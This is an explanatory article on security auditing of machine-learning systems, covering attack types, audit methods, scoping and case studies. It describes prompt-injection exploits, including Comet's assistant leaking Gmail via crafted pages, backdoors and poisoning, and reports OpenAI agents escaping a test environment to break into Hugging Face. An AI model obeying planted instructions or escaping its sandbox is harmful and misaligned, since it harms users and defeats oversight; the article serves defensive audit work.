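# Security audits of machine-learning systems: what they can establish and where they give false assurance

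## What a security audit of a machine-learning system is

A security audit of a machine-learning system examines the system against stated security claims or criteria and ends in a report. In machine learning, an algorithm derives a program's behaviour from examples, rather than engineers writing it rule by rule. Spam filters, face-recognition gates and chatbots are built this way. The auditor tries to determine whether an attacker could reach the system's data, tamper with the model or use its behaviour for their own ends, and whether anyone would notice.

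People from quite different professions do this work. An accountant who inspects staff access records and a hired hacker who tries to steal the model may both deliver an "audit report" on the same product, but the two reports will have little in common.

### The parts of the system

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data in the world to the model's outputs. A coarser division into six parts is enough for a present-day product.

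Data collection and storage come first. In Google's neural translation system, which McGraw and colleagues use as their example, the raw data included Wikipedia articles and news sites. Software arranged the text into sentence pairs in two languages, and engineers held some pairs back for testing. A business product may take in customers' uploaded files or a live feed from a partner. Every upload form and every program that reads an incoming file is a possible way in for an attacker.

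Training turns the data into a model. A learning algorithm runs over the examples many times and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Anley, 2022), a paper from the security company NCC Group, is a collection of notes meant to improve audits and code reviews. Anley reported that several popular frameworks came with training servers that accepted work from anyone who could connect, with no password. Training machines often shared a cloud environment with the live product, so an intruder in one could reach the other.

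Training produces a weights file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. The file can also be dangerous to its owner, because some formats hold code as well as numbers. Many Python libraries saved models in a format called pickle, which can execute code when a program loads the file. Anley advised treating a downloaded model like a downloaded program.

Serving software loads the weights, accepts inputs, runs the model and returns its outputs, usually over a network. Practitioners call this stage inference.

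The model is part of a larger application. With a language model, the application usually includes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and often retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. It may also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line; a model that takes actions through tools is an agent. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) describes a commercial example, an AI contract analyst called Leah, which reads contracts, picks out key dates and obligations, and fills in the contract record automatically. ContractPod built Leah on its own technology and that of OpenAI, Zuva AI and IBM, and runs the product on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a customer using this one assistant depends on five companies.

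The logs come last, and they record requests, answers, tool calls and changes to the system. The process can then start again. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021) depicts the life cycle as a loop in which monitoring shows when performance has dropped, and developers then gather fresh data and retrain. If that data comes from live use, what users type can shape the next version of the model.

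### The attacks

The most widely usable definitions are in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model produces a wrong output. Researchers have stuck small patches on stop signs and made a vision model classify the signs as 45 mph speed-limit signs.

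Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with its developer's trusted instructions, because the model may follow instructions in the untrusted text. An attacker can type these instructions directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plant them in a web page or document that the model will read later. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to try to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous.

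In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be as simple as a square of white pixels in a photograph. An attacker with access to the weights or the training code can also install a backdoor.

In model theft, also called model extraction, the attacker copies the weights file, or sends the model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a particular record was in the training data, which is a serious leak if, for example, the data came from one clinic's patients. In training-data extraction, the attacker prompts a generative model until it reproduces passages it was trained on.

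Attackers can also break in by ordinary means, such as a stolen password, an unpatched software library or a storage folder left open to the public. Vassilev and colleagues leave these attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, but an auditor has to cover them, because a thief who finds the model's weights in an open folder can take them without knowing anything about machine learning.

### Why learned behaviour changes the job

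A flaw in ordinary software is usually in a specific part of the code. Anley describes an application that built the path to its model file partly from text the user supplied, so an attacker could direct it to a file of their own. A reviewer can find the line responsible, a developer can rewrite it, and a second test can confirm the repair.

A flaw in what a model has learned may not correspond to any line of code. McGraw and colleagues recall a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. The training code could have been faultless. The flaw came from the photographs and was encoded in a great many numbers inside the model, which nobody can read as a programmer reads code. AI Sweden's *Understanding AI security* likewise traces many such weaknesses to the data, the learning process or the mathematics of the model. Fixing them means changing the data,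 training the model further or adding a guard around it, and each of these can change behaviour elsewhere. For instance, according to Anley, training a classifier to withstand adversarial examples reportedly lowers its accuracy and may expose it to other attacks.

Outputs can also vary. Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so a chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model resists the attack, and testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture, but a copy retrained on the same data may give a different one because training starts from random values. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested.

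Cryptographers can prove that some schemes are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. An auditor can report that particular attacks failed, but this does not show that all attacks will fail.

### The kinds of work sold as an audit

| Kind of work | What the auditor does | Question it answers |
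|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 attestation | Checks evidence that described controls exist and, in Type 2, that they operated over a period | Did the company run the controls it describes? |
| ISO certification | Compares an organisation's management system with a standard | Does the organisation manage these risks in the way the standard requires? |
| Penetration test | Tries to break in, within an agreed time and scope | Could these testers get in? |
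| Code and architecture review | Reads the design, source code and configuration | Where is the system built weakly? |
| Model red-teaming | Attacks the model's behaviour | Can an attacker make the model misbehave, and how often? |

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant checks a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A control is any safeguard or routine, such as a regular review of who may open customer files. The examination produces a report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated. The Cloud Security Alliance compares Type 1 to a snapshot and Type 2 to a movie. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and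 SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report contains the company's description of its system, a written assertion by its management, and the auditor's opinion with the tests and their results.

ContractPod's report illustrates what such an opinion covers. It spans October 2023 to September 2024 and three of the five categories, which the company selected. The auditor concluded that, "in all material respects", the description was accurate, the controls were suitably designed and they operated effectively. The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", but it assumes that Microsoft's controls and the customers' own also worked, and the auditor examined neither. The opinion does not address whether a deceptively worded contract could mislead Leah.

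Certification focuses on the organisation. ISO, the international standards body, describes ISO/IEC 27001 as a framework for managing information-security risk, with 93 controls that range from company policies to cryptography. ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar framework for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The certification body DQS describes a two-stage audit against ISO/IEC 42001 that leads to a certificate, which is maintained through periodic surveillance. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including how they calculate audit time, according to iTeh. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* distinguishes the standard, which addresses organisational practices, from the EU AI Act, which addresses individual AI systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows a buyer that the supplier has a conforming process for handling AI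 risk, but it gives no test result for any particular model.

*CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines penetration testing as trying to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". In the service description *Network Penetration Testing* (2022), a supplier promises an executive overview, a summary of risks ordered by severity, the technical details of each issue, recommendations, and the full test results. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* compares the exercise to a financial audit, in that it is an outside check on whether the team's own routine for finding flaws is good enough, rather than the main way to find them.

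Code and architecture reviewers examine a system's internals. In the architectural risk analysis that McGraw and colleagues practise, the reviewer goes through the design component by component, looking for risks that arise from how the parts fit together and paying less attention to single bugs. A code reviewer reads the source code for problems such as passwords left in notebooks or programs that load model files from untrusted sources. The report lists weaknesses, their locations and ways to control them. Such a review can catch a flaw before the system is built, but it cannot establish how the trained model will behave, because the source code does not contain that behaviour.

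Vassilev and colleagues define model red-teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. Testers write jailbreaks, hide instructions in documents or distort images. A usable report includes the model version, the attacks, the number of attempts and what counted as success, because a success rate means little without them.

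Suppose someone hides an instruction in a contract and uploads the contract to an assistant that can edit the customer's records. A SOC 2 auditor might check whether the company approves changes and reviews access rights, and find no problems. A penetration tester might attack the upload form and also find none. A code reviewer would see that the model can write to the records without approval. Only the red-teamer would learn how often the model obeys the hidden instruction.

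### How the practice developed

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in the United States, published the analysis by McGraw and colleagues in January 2020. They thought machine-learning security was repeating the "penetrate and patch" pattern of early software security, in which hackers publicised one exploit after another and companies patched each in turn. To avoid this, they listed 78 risks, sorted by component, that an engineer could apply to a specific system. Adversarial examples ranked first and data poisoning second, but the top ten also included overfitting, which occurs when a model memorises its training data and does not require an attacker.

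MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, followed with *Odyssey* in April 2021. In it, Winder and colleagues argued that attacks on machine learning, though new, violate integrity, availability and confidentiality, which security staff already knew how to discuss. They then placed attacks and countermeasures at the stages of the life cycle where each applies. In one of their cases, researchers defeated a malware detector from the company Cylance by adding strings to malicious files without changing the files' behaviour.

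NCC Group's July 2022 paper grew out of its work for clients. Anley told The Daily Swig that a growing number of customers had been deploying machine learning since about 2015, while there was a sizeable academic literature but little practical discussion. He also complained that the field had "no common language". The company's researchers reproduced published results on four kinds of attack, including membership inference and backdoor poisoning, and built working exploits for model files.

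All three works predate ChatGPT and the term "prompt injection". The 2025 NIST taxonomy later supplied much of the missing vocabulary, including terms for attacks on language models and agents. Practitioners still organize audits around the system's life cycle, but with current targets. *AI System Intrusion Methodology*, a guide by Bader, a penetration tester at CGI in France, divides an audit into data intake, the training environment, and the model files with the systems that load them. Testers look for both old and new flaws. In one worked scenario, on a retail-forecasting platform, the tester reads server files through a misconfigured file reader and also submits absurd sales records that bias some regional forecasts by 15%.

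In another of Bader's scenarios, the intruder changes a configuration file so that training rewards a social network's bot detector for ignoring one disinformation campaign. The retrained detector performs as well as before on the company's existing tests but misses that campaign completely.

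## Setting the scope, the claims and the auditor's access

The auditor and the client first have to agree on claims that evidence could refute, because nobody can test whether a system is secure without knowing what needs protecting and from whom. A testable claim specifies an asset (the thing to protect), an attacker with stated abilities, a version of the system and a period. For example, "In March, a customer with one ordinary account could not read another customer's files in version 2.1" is testable, because a single case of such a customer reading someone else's file would refute it. "Customer data is safe" is too vague to test because it specifies only an asset.

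A company's own promises are a good source of claims to audit. Meta wanted to offer AI summaries of WhatsApp chats, but a model needs readable text, and Meta's servers normally cannot read the chats because they are end-to-end encrypted. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that Meta chose to process the messages in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a server that even its operator should be unable to look into. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues examined the service for NCC Group in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (2025), using seven assurances Meta had specified. One was that Meta cannot reach user data, even through administrators or people with physical access to the machines. This is close to a testable claim because the asset and the attacker are clear.

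Some of the answers were conditional. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that nobody could feasibly target an individual user, provided that Meta did not collude with Fastly or Cloudflare, two outside companies that run parts of the service. Repeating the conclusion without this condition overstates what the auditors found.

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, audited the same service for the security company Trail of Bits, working from ten questions. One was whether Meta could route particular users to particular hardware, which an engineer can settle by examining the system. Another was whether the code followed industry best practices, which depends on whose practices the auditor has in mind. A client that has made no promises for an audit to test can take testable requirements from the AI Security Verification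 Standard, a catalogue from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

### Four claims for a hospital assistant

A hypothetical hospital runs an AI assistant on its website. A patient signs in and types a question. The software retrieves passages from that patient's record, adds them to the model's input and displays the model's reply. The model can also book, move and cancel appointments through a tool. Receptionists use the same assistant, but they can look up any patient.

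The hospital started from an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. A contractor then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on old messages between patients and receptionists. The version in use, release 3.2, consists of one weights file, one system prompt and one set of tool permissions. The hospital commissions an audit of that release for January to June 2026.

| Area | Claim about release 3.2, January to June 2026 | Asset | Attacker |
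|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A person signed in as a patient cannot obtain another patient's record or messages through the assistant | Records and messages | A patient with one ordinary account |
| Integrity | The servers ran only the weights file that the hospital had approved, and no single contractor could replace it | The weights file | An employee of the fine-tuning contractor |
| Behaviour | Instructions hidden in a referral letter lead to an unrequested booking, change or cancellation in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts | Appointments | An outsider who can send the hospital a document |
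| Monitoring | If one account opens more than 50 patients' records in an hour, the security team gets an alert within 15 minutes | Access logs and alerts | A thief with a receptionist's password |

The data claim covers two failures. The software might retrieve the wrong person's record, or the model might repeat a message it memorised during fine-tuning. An auditor who tests only the first has not tested the whole claim. The behaviour claim contains a rate because the model's outputs vary. That rate means little until the hospital and the auditor agree on which hidden instructions to try. The hospital decides the threshold. A rate of 1 in 100 might be tolerable for a moved check-up but far too high for a cancelled chemotherapy session.

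The period an audit covers determines what evidence the auditor needs. Testers who attack the assistant for two weeks in June learn how it behaved in June. To say anything about January, the auditor also needs change records showing that nobody altered the system prompt or the permissions in between.

The four claims leave out a good deal, including a receptionist looking up a neighbour out of curiosity and bad medical advice given to an honest patient. The hospital may have sound reasons for this, but the audit report should still list the omissions, because people who see four confirmed claims will tend to assume the rest of the system passed too.

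### What published audits have covered

OWASP's AI Testing Guide sorts tests into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. Version 1.0 was released in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. For agents, OWASP's *AI security testing* extends the scope to their tools, the software that coordinates them, the channels between them and whatever they store between steps. Published audits have covered the application and infrastructure much more thoroughly than the model and data.

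An early example, *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), examines the software for a popular vision model that locates objects in images in real time. Two Trail of Bits consultants first drew up a threat model with six kinds of attacker, from a user who submits images to a contributor who controls part of the source code. Two others then reviewed one exact version of the code. Each stage took two engineer-weeks. The team excluded third-party libraries, except where a compromised library would affect YOLOv7 itself. It also had no time to check the code for the model's components against the academic papers that define them.

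Crighton and colleagues reported 12 findings, of which five were high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. Seven concerned data validation, meaning that the program used input it should have checked first. All five high-severity flaws could let an attacker run commands on a victim's machine, for instance through a malicious model file. They concluded that the code was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles.

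Their threat model included poisoned training images, but the review consisted of reading and scanning code. It did not include attempts to make a trained detector misread a picture, so a developer could fix all 12 problems and still not know how the detector responds to a sticker on a stop sign.

The WhatsApp audits were far larger. Hess and colleagues spent 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, with full access to the source code, documentation and running machines, and reported 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days and reported 21 findings. Both teams found that the phone app did not properly check the firmware version of the server's processor. Only Hess and colleagues reported that the servers loaded models from pickle files, which can carry executable code, and only Bakos Lang and colleagues reported a finding on prompt injection. Two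 experienced teams with similar scopes therefore produced different lists, and neither was complete.

Bakos Lang and colleagues read the system prompts, assessed the choice of model and analysed prompt injection. They judged that the worst outcome would be an incorrect summary, because the summarising model has no access to sensitive functions. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that someone who joins a chat late, and cannot see the earlier messages, could plant text that makes the summary leak them. They rated the finding low, and Meta has since fixed the problem.

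A third product, Comet, received a very different kind of audit. Comet is Perplexity's web browser, with an AI assistant that can read pages and act in the user's accounts. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers first divided the product into two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and worked out which of the assistant's tools moved data between them. They then built web pages that exploited those tools. When a user asked for a summary of one of these pages, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker. One working exploit refutes a claim that this cannot happen, but the published account does not give the number of attempts, so a reader cannot calculate an attack success rate.

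| Layer | YOLOv7 | WhatsApp (two audits) | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Code that reads images, datasets and configuration files | Phone apps, server programs, system prompts | The assistant's tools and its handling of web pages |
| Model | Model code, at a high level | Choice of model; prompt injection, mainly by analysis | Prompt-injection attacks on the assistant |
| Infrastructure | Inference-server code | Sealed environments, encryption, server configuration | Data flows between browser and servers |
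| Data | Code that downloads datasets | Users' messages in transit and during processing | Emails and browsing data within the assistant's reach |

None of these audits examined the contents of the training data. Suppliers were mostly out of scope too. Both WhatsApp teams excluded the services of Fastly and Cloudflare and the firmware from the chip makers AMD and NVIDIA, although Meta's promises depend on all four companies. Bakos Lang and colleagues also excluded the many software libraries the code relies on. These exclusions are reasonable ways to fit an audit into a budget, but an attacker can still target the excluded parts.

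The WhatsApp audit only partly covered detection. The auditors checked whether outsiders could discover that Meta had altered the server software, but did not stage an attack to see whether Meta's security staff would notice. They treated the logs mainly as a way private messages might leak.

Microsoft's guidance had called for a broader scope years earlier. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) includes the training data and the systems that store it in the threat model, and says reviewers should assume that an attacker has already corrupted both the data and its provider. Its questions for the review meeting include "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Others cover who can contribute to the training data, whether the team can return to an earlier model, and how anyone would notice outputs that were wrong but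 caused no error messages. Marshall and colleagues wrote the questions partly because security engineers and data scientists seldom have each other's skills.

Some auditors examine how maintainers work as well as the code. In its audits of several projects, Alpha-Omega, which supports security work on open-source software, looked at how maintainers review changes and respond to reports.

Published audits may also be unrepresentative, because clients usually decide whether to release them. In 2026, Trail of Bits' service page showed only two public AI and machine-learning assessments, both from 2023, and omitted the company's WhatsApp and Comet work.

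A narrow scope does most harm when readers apply its result to the whole organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it, all of which could occur at the hospital:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the patients' assistant, while a test version for receptionists has wider permissions and weaker safeguards.
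- **Configuration drift.** The weights stay the same, but someone connects a new tool or relaxes a filter after the test.
- **Unsafe combinations.** The model passes its tests and so does the booking system, but the model can pass the booking system an instruction that neither team considered.
- **Boundary mismatch.** The public website has strong protection, and the contractor's training machine has very little.

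### What the auditor can see

With query access, often called black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. This can be enough to refute the hospital's data claim, because the claim is false if a patient receives somebody else's record. Query access cannot show which weights file produced the answer.

An auditor with the weights can compute the file's digital fingerprint and compare it with the approved one. They can also run thousands of attacks on a private copy and inspect the model's internal values as it runs, which is known as white-box access. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some of the internals. With the training data, the auditor can search for planted examples and for patients' messages that should never have been included. The logs show what happened in the months before the audit. Interviews with staff reveal where practice departs from policy and sometimes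 uncover an undocumented system.

Clients sometimes grant little of this. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the three had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions fixed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

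Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that link how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion to how much access the auditor had. They designed the levels for frontier developers, the companies with the most capable general-purpose models, and the levels cover safety as well as security.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
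| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some model internals, samples of training data and logs, past incidents, staff from several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
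| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call the uncertainty very high. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

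The entries under "can detect" are reasoned expectations, drawn largely from auditing in other industries. Nobody has planted known problems in a company and counted how many an audit at each level finds. The scheme can still help readers interpret a much smaller report. Suppose the hospital's auditor spends three weeks querying the assistant and interviews two managers. That resembles AAL-1, at which auditors largely accept the client's statements without checking them, so a conclusion that nobody replaced the weights file would depend on the contractor's own statement.

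### How much access is enough

Auditors tend to ask for more access, while companies resist because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps an audit compared with two other resources, data (the number of queries) and compute. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job on models where they already knew the right answer. They varied the probe's depth of access to the model, its number of queries and its size, and ran each combination 64 times. If a probe with shallow access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

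Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers to test this. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, whereas deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries help most because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs.

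The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored this with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Giving them access to every layer raised the average to roughly 0.7.

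The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and probes had to tell whether a reply was a lie. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Access to further layers added almost nothing. The probes' average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were absent from their training, even with full access and the most data, and extra data often made it worse.

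None of these tasks is a break-in, and the first two used toy classifiers with five inputs, so the figures do not transfer to a security audit, though the pattern probably does, at least partly. The hospital's behaviour claim is about how often something happens in the outputs, so its auditor may learn more from another thousand attempts than from the weights. The integrity claim is closer to the second task. If the contractor might show the auditor one model and run another for patients, more queries will not show which model patients get, and the auditor needs to see the servers.

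### Paradox.ai and the forgotten test account

An auditor with broad access can still miss an account that nobody has listed. Paradox.ai makes Olivia, a chatbot that interviews job applicants for large employers. Many McDonald's restaurants use it through a site called McHire. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had completed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. The company also had penetration tests every year.

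In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire. Restaurant owners had to sign in through McDonald's central login system, but SecurityWeek reports that Paradox.ai's staff had a separate sign-in page. The researchers entered "123456" as both the username and the password, and became administrators of a test restaurant.

From there they found a second flaw, which Communications of the ACM identifies as an insecure direct object reference, meaning that the software gives a record to anyone who requests it by number without checking whether that person is allowed to see it. Together, the two flaws made up to 64 million records accessible without anyone having to deceive the chatbot. The records included names, email addresses and phone numbers. *Security flaw in McDonald's AI recruitment system exposes data of millions*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute,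 INCIBE, also lists transcripts of the chatbot's interviews.

Paradox.ai replied in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the researchers had contacted it on 30 June and that it had resolved the problem within hours. It said that they had viewed five candidates' information and that none had leaked. The 64 million figure therefore counts the records an intruder could have reached, and there is no evidence that anyone stole them. The company also said that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, that it should have closed the account, and that its yearly penetration tests had missed it.

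When Krebs on Security asked Paradox.ai how it had passed its 2019 audits, the company said that at the time it had not held its contractors to the security standards it applied internally. It said this had changed and that it had updated its password requirements several times since.

This may explain the 2019 audits, which could not show that the system was secure in 2025 anyway. It does not explain why the account stayed open through years of penetration tests. Krebs on Security does not report what the testers were asked to attack. They may have been told to test only the customers' login, or they may have had the staff page in scope and never tried the password. A reader of the test reports would need to know which, because in the first case the testers did their job and the scope was wrong.

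Krebs on Security also found weak passwords beyond the one old account. In June 2025, malware on a Paradox.ai developer's own device stole hundreds of passwords. At one point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a second proof of identity at login since 2020.

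Starting the scope from the asset makes this kind of gap less likely. Paradox.ai's testers could have started with the applicants' records and listed every account, sign-in page and program that could reach them, including any that belonged to contractors or were set up for testing. At the hospital, the same method would start with the patient records and should find any login that the fine-tuning contractor still has.

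## Checking who and what can reach the data

Private data can leave a machine-learning system in two ways. Someone may gain access to the company's storage, or the trained model may reveal the data in its answers. An auditor can check the storage by reading and testing the account's settings. Finding out what a model has memorised requires statistics, and the results are harder to interpret.

### Who can open the data stores

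The auditor starts with an inventory, because nobody can check permissions on a data store they don't know about. The hypothetical hospital has the old messages the contractor used for fine-tuning, the patient records, the search index the retrieval software built from those records, and the conversation logs. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking whether the team catalogues its training data and controls who can add, change or delete entries. The auditor then compares the hospital's list with evidence that its authors did not write, such as the cloud provider's bill, the file paths in the training code and the backup schedule. If a store appears there but not on the list, the inventory is incomplete. Even if everything matches, there may be copies that leave no trace in those places, such as messages on a contractor's laptop or a sample of conversations that a developer emailed to a colleague.

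Logs are easy to overlook in an audit. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for other systems. The researchers had listed DeepSeek's internet-facing addresses and checked which accepted connections on unusual ports. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. An audit of only the model or the training data would have missed the exposed logs.

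The auditor next checks accounts, keys and storage permissions. For each store, the auditor gets a list of every person and program that can read it, and asks the store's owner to justify each entry. The list should come from the system that enforces the permissions, since staff may not remember an account like Paradox.ai's old test login. Programs usually identify themselves with an access key, a long password that developers sometimes leave in notebooks and configuration files, so the auditor searches those too. Finally, the auditor signs in with an ordinary account and requests a file that the account should not be able to read. A refusal proves only that this account could not read this file by this route on that day. Someone who has copied a valid key could still read whatever that key allows, because the store would treat them as the key's owner.

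Many AI products keep several customers' data in one database and rely on labels to show which customer owns each record. To test this separation, the auditor sets up two customer accounts and places a unique made-up phrase in the first customer's files. From the second account, the auditor tries to retrieve the phrase by searching, by requesting the record by its number and by asking the assistant. The auditor should also ask a question that the first customer has just asked, in case the software reuses stored answers. Even if every attempt fails, the result covers only the routes tried. The labels also stop working if the supplier trains one shared model on several customers' files, because the weights do not record which customer a memorised sentence came from.

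An audit should check retrieval separately. The software typically cuts documents into passages and fetches those closest in meaning to the question, regardless of the user's permissions. It also tends to read the records through a single account with broad access, so the record system's limits on each user do not apply. The software should therefore discard every passage the user is not allowed to see before sending the rest to the model. Some developers instead tell the model to keep other people's records confidential, but prompt injection can override that instruction.

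At the hospital, the auditor could plant a phrase in one test patient's record, sign in as another test patient and ask questions worded to match the phrase. The auditor needs to see the passages that the software sent to the model as well as the reply, because a model can receive the wrong patient's record and not mention it. The auditor should also withdraw a receptionist's access and repeat the test, since an index that copies permissions once a night won't reflect the change until the next copy. Passing these tests shows that the filter worked for those users and questions, but the tests don't cover the other half of the hospital's data claim, which concerns memorised messages.

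### What the trained model gives away

A membership inference test relies on models tending to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. The auditor collects some texts from the training data and some comparable texts from outside it, and scores each one. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the logarithm of the text's probability under the fine-tuned model minus the logarithm of its probability under the original model. The auditor guesses that every text scoring above some threshold was in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training texts correctly identified, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outside texts wrongly identified as training data.

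The two groups of texts must differ only in whether the model was trained on them. If the training texts are all older than the outside texts, an attack can appear to work by recognising older language. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier findings that most attacks on language models did no better than guesswork once this kind of difference was gone. Auditors therefore often invent records, called canaries, then put a random half of them into the training data and hold back the rest for comparison.

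A membership test that fails to detect training data is weak evidence of privacy. Rossi and colleagues tested Pythia-12b, an open model with public training data, on random strings such as file fingerprints that occur naturally in that data. For each real string, they generated 127 new ones in the same format. On strings from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, a simple attack scored 50.3%, where guessing would score 50%, even though the model had trained on them. When they combined several attacks and pooled 100 strings, they found strong evidence that the model had trained on the Stack Exchange data (p = 0.0001). Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes a newer attack, CAMIA, that nearly doubles the detection accuracy of earlier ones, so it may detect training data that an older tool missed.

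In a training-data extraction test, the auditor gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. Mitchell and colleagues supplied 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked for the next 10. They subtracted the number of successes on canaries (test sequences) the model had never seen, since some endings are easy to guess. A real success is hard to dispute because the model's output contains the private text.

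A failed extraction test shows much less than a successful one. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports extraction and membership tests on a small Llama model. For text that appeared once in the training data, the extraction rate was 0.003, but the membership test scored 0.66, clearly better than guesswork, so the training had left a detectable trace. Extraction rates rose to 0.69 and 0.94 for text that appeared more often. This repetition matters at the hospital because a message that patients quoted in several replies may occur many times in the fine-tuning files.

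The model may also reveal the data only when given a different prompt. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) trained two small language models to produce a secret after a special trigger phrase. The trigger recovered the secret in at least 98% of attempts, while the words preceding the secret in its document almost never did. After Che and colleagues used standard methods to make the models forget the secret, the models passed the usual check, but the trigger still worked at least 81% of the time. The attacker in this experiment controls the training run, as the hospital's contractor does.

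Che and colleagues also showed that an auditor can mistake a correct guess for a leak. Someone could correctly guess 32% of their more predictable canaries without consulting the fine-tuned model. An assistant that completes "Your appointment is on" with a plausible date may therefore not be reproducing a patient's data. None of the audits they tried caught every leak they had planted, so an auditor should run both membership and extraction tests and report the prompts used.

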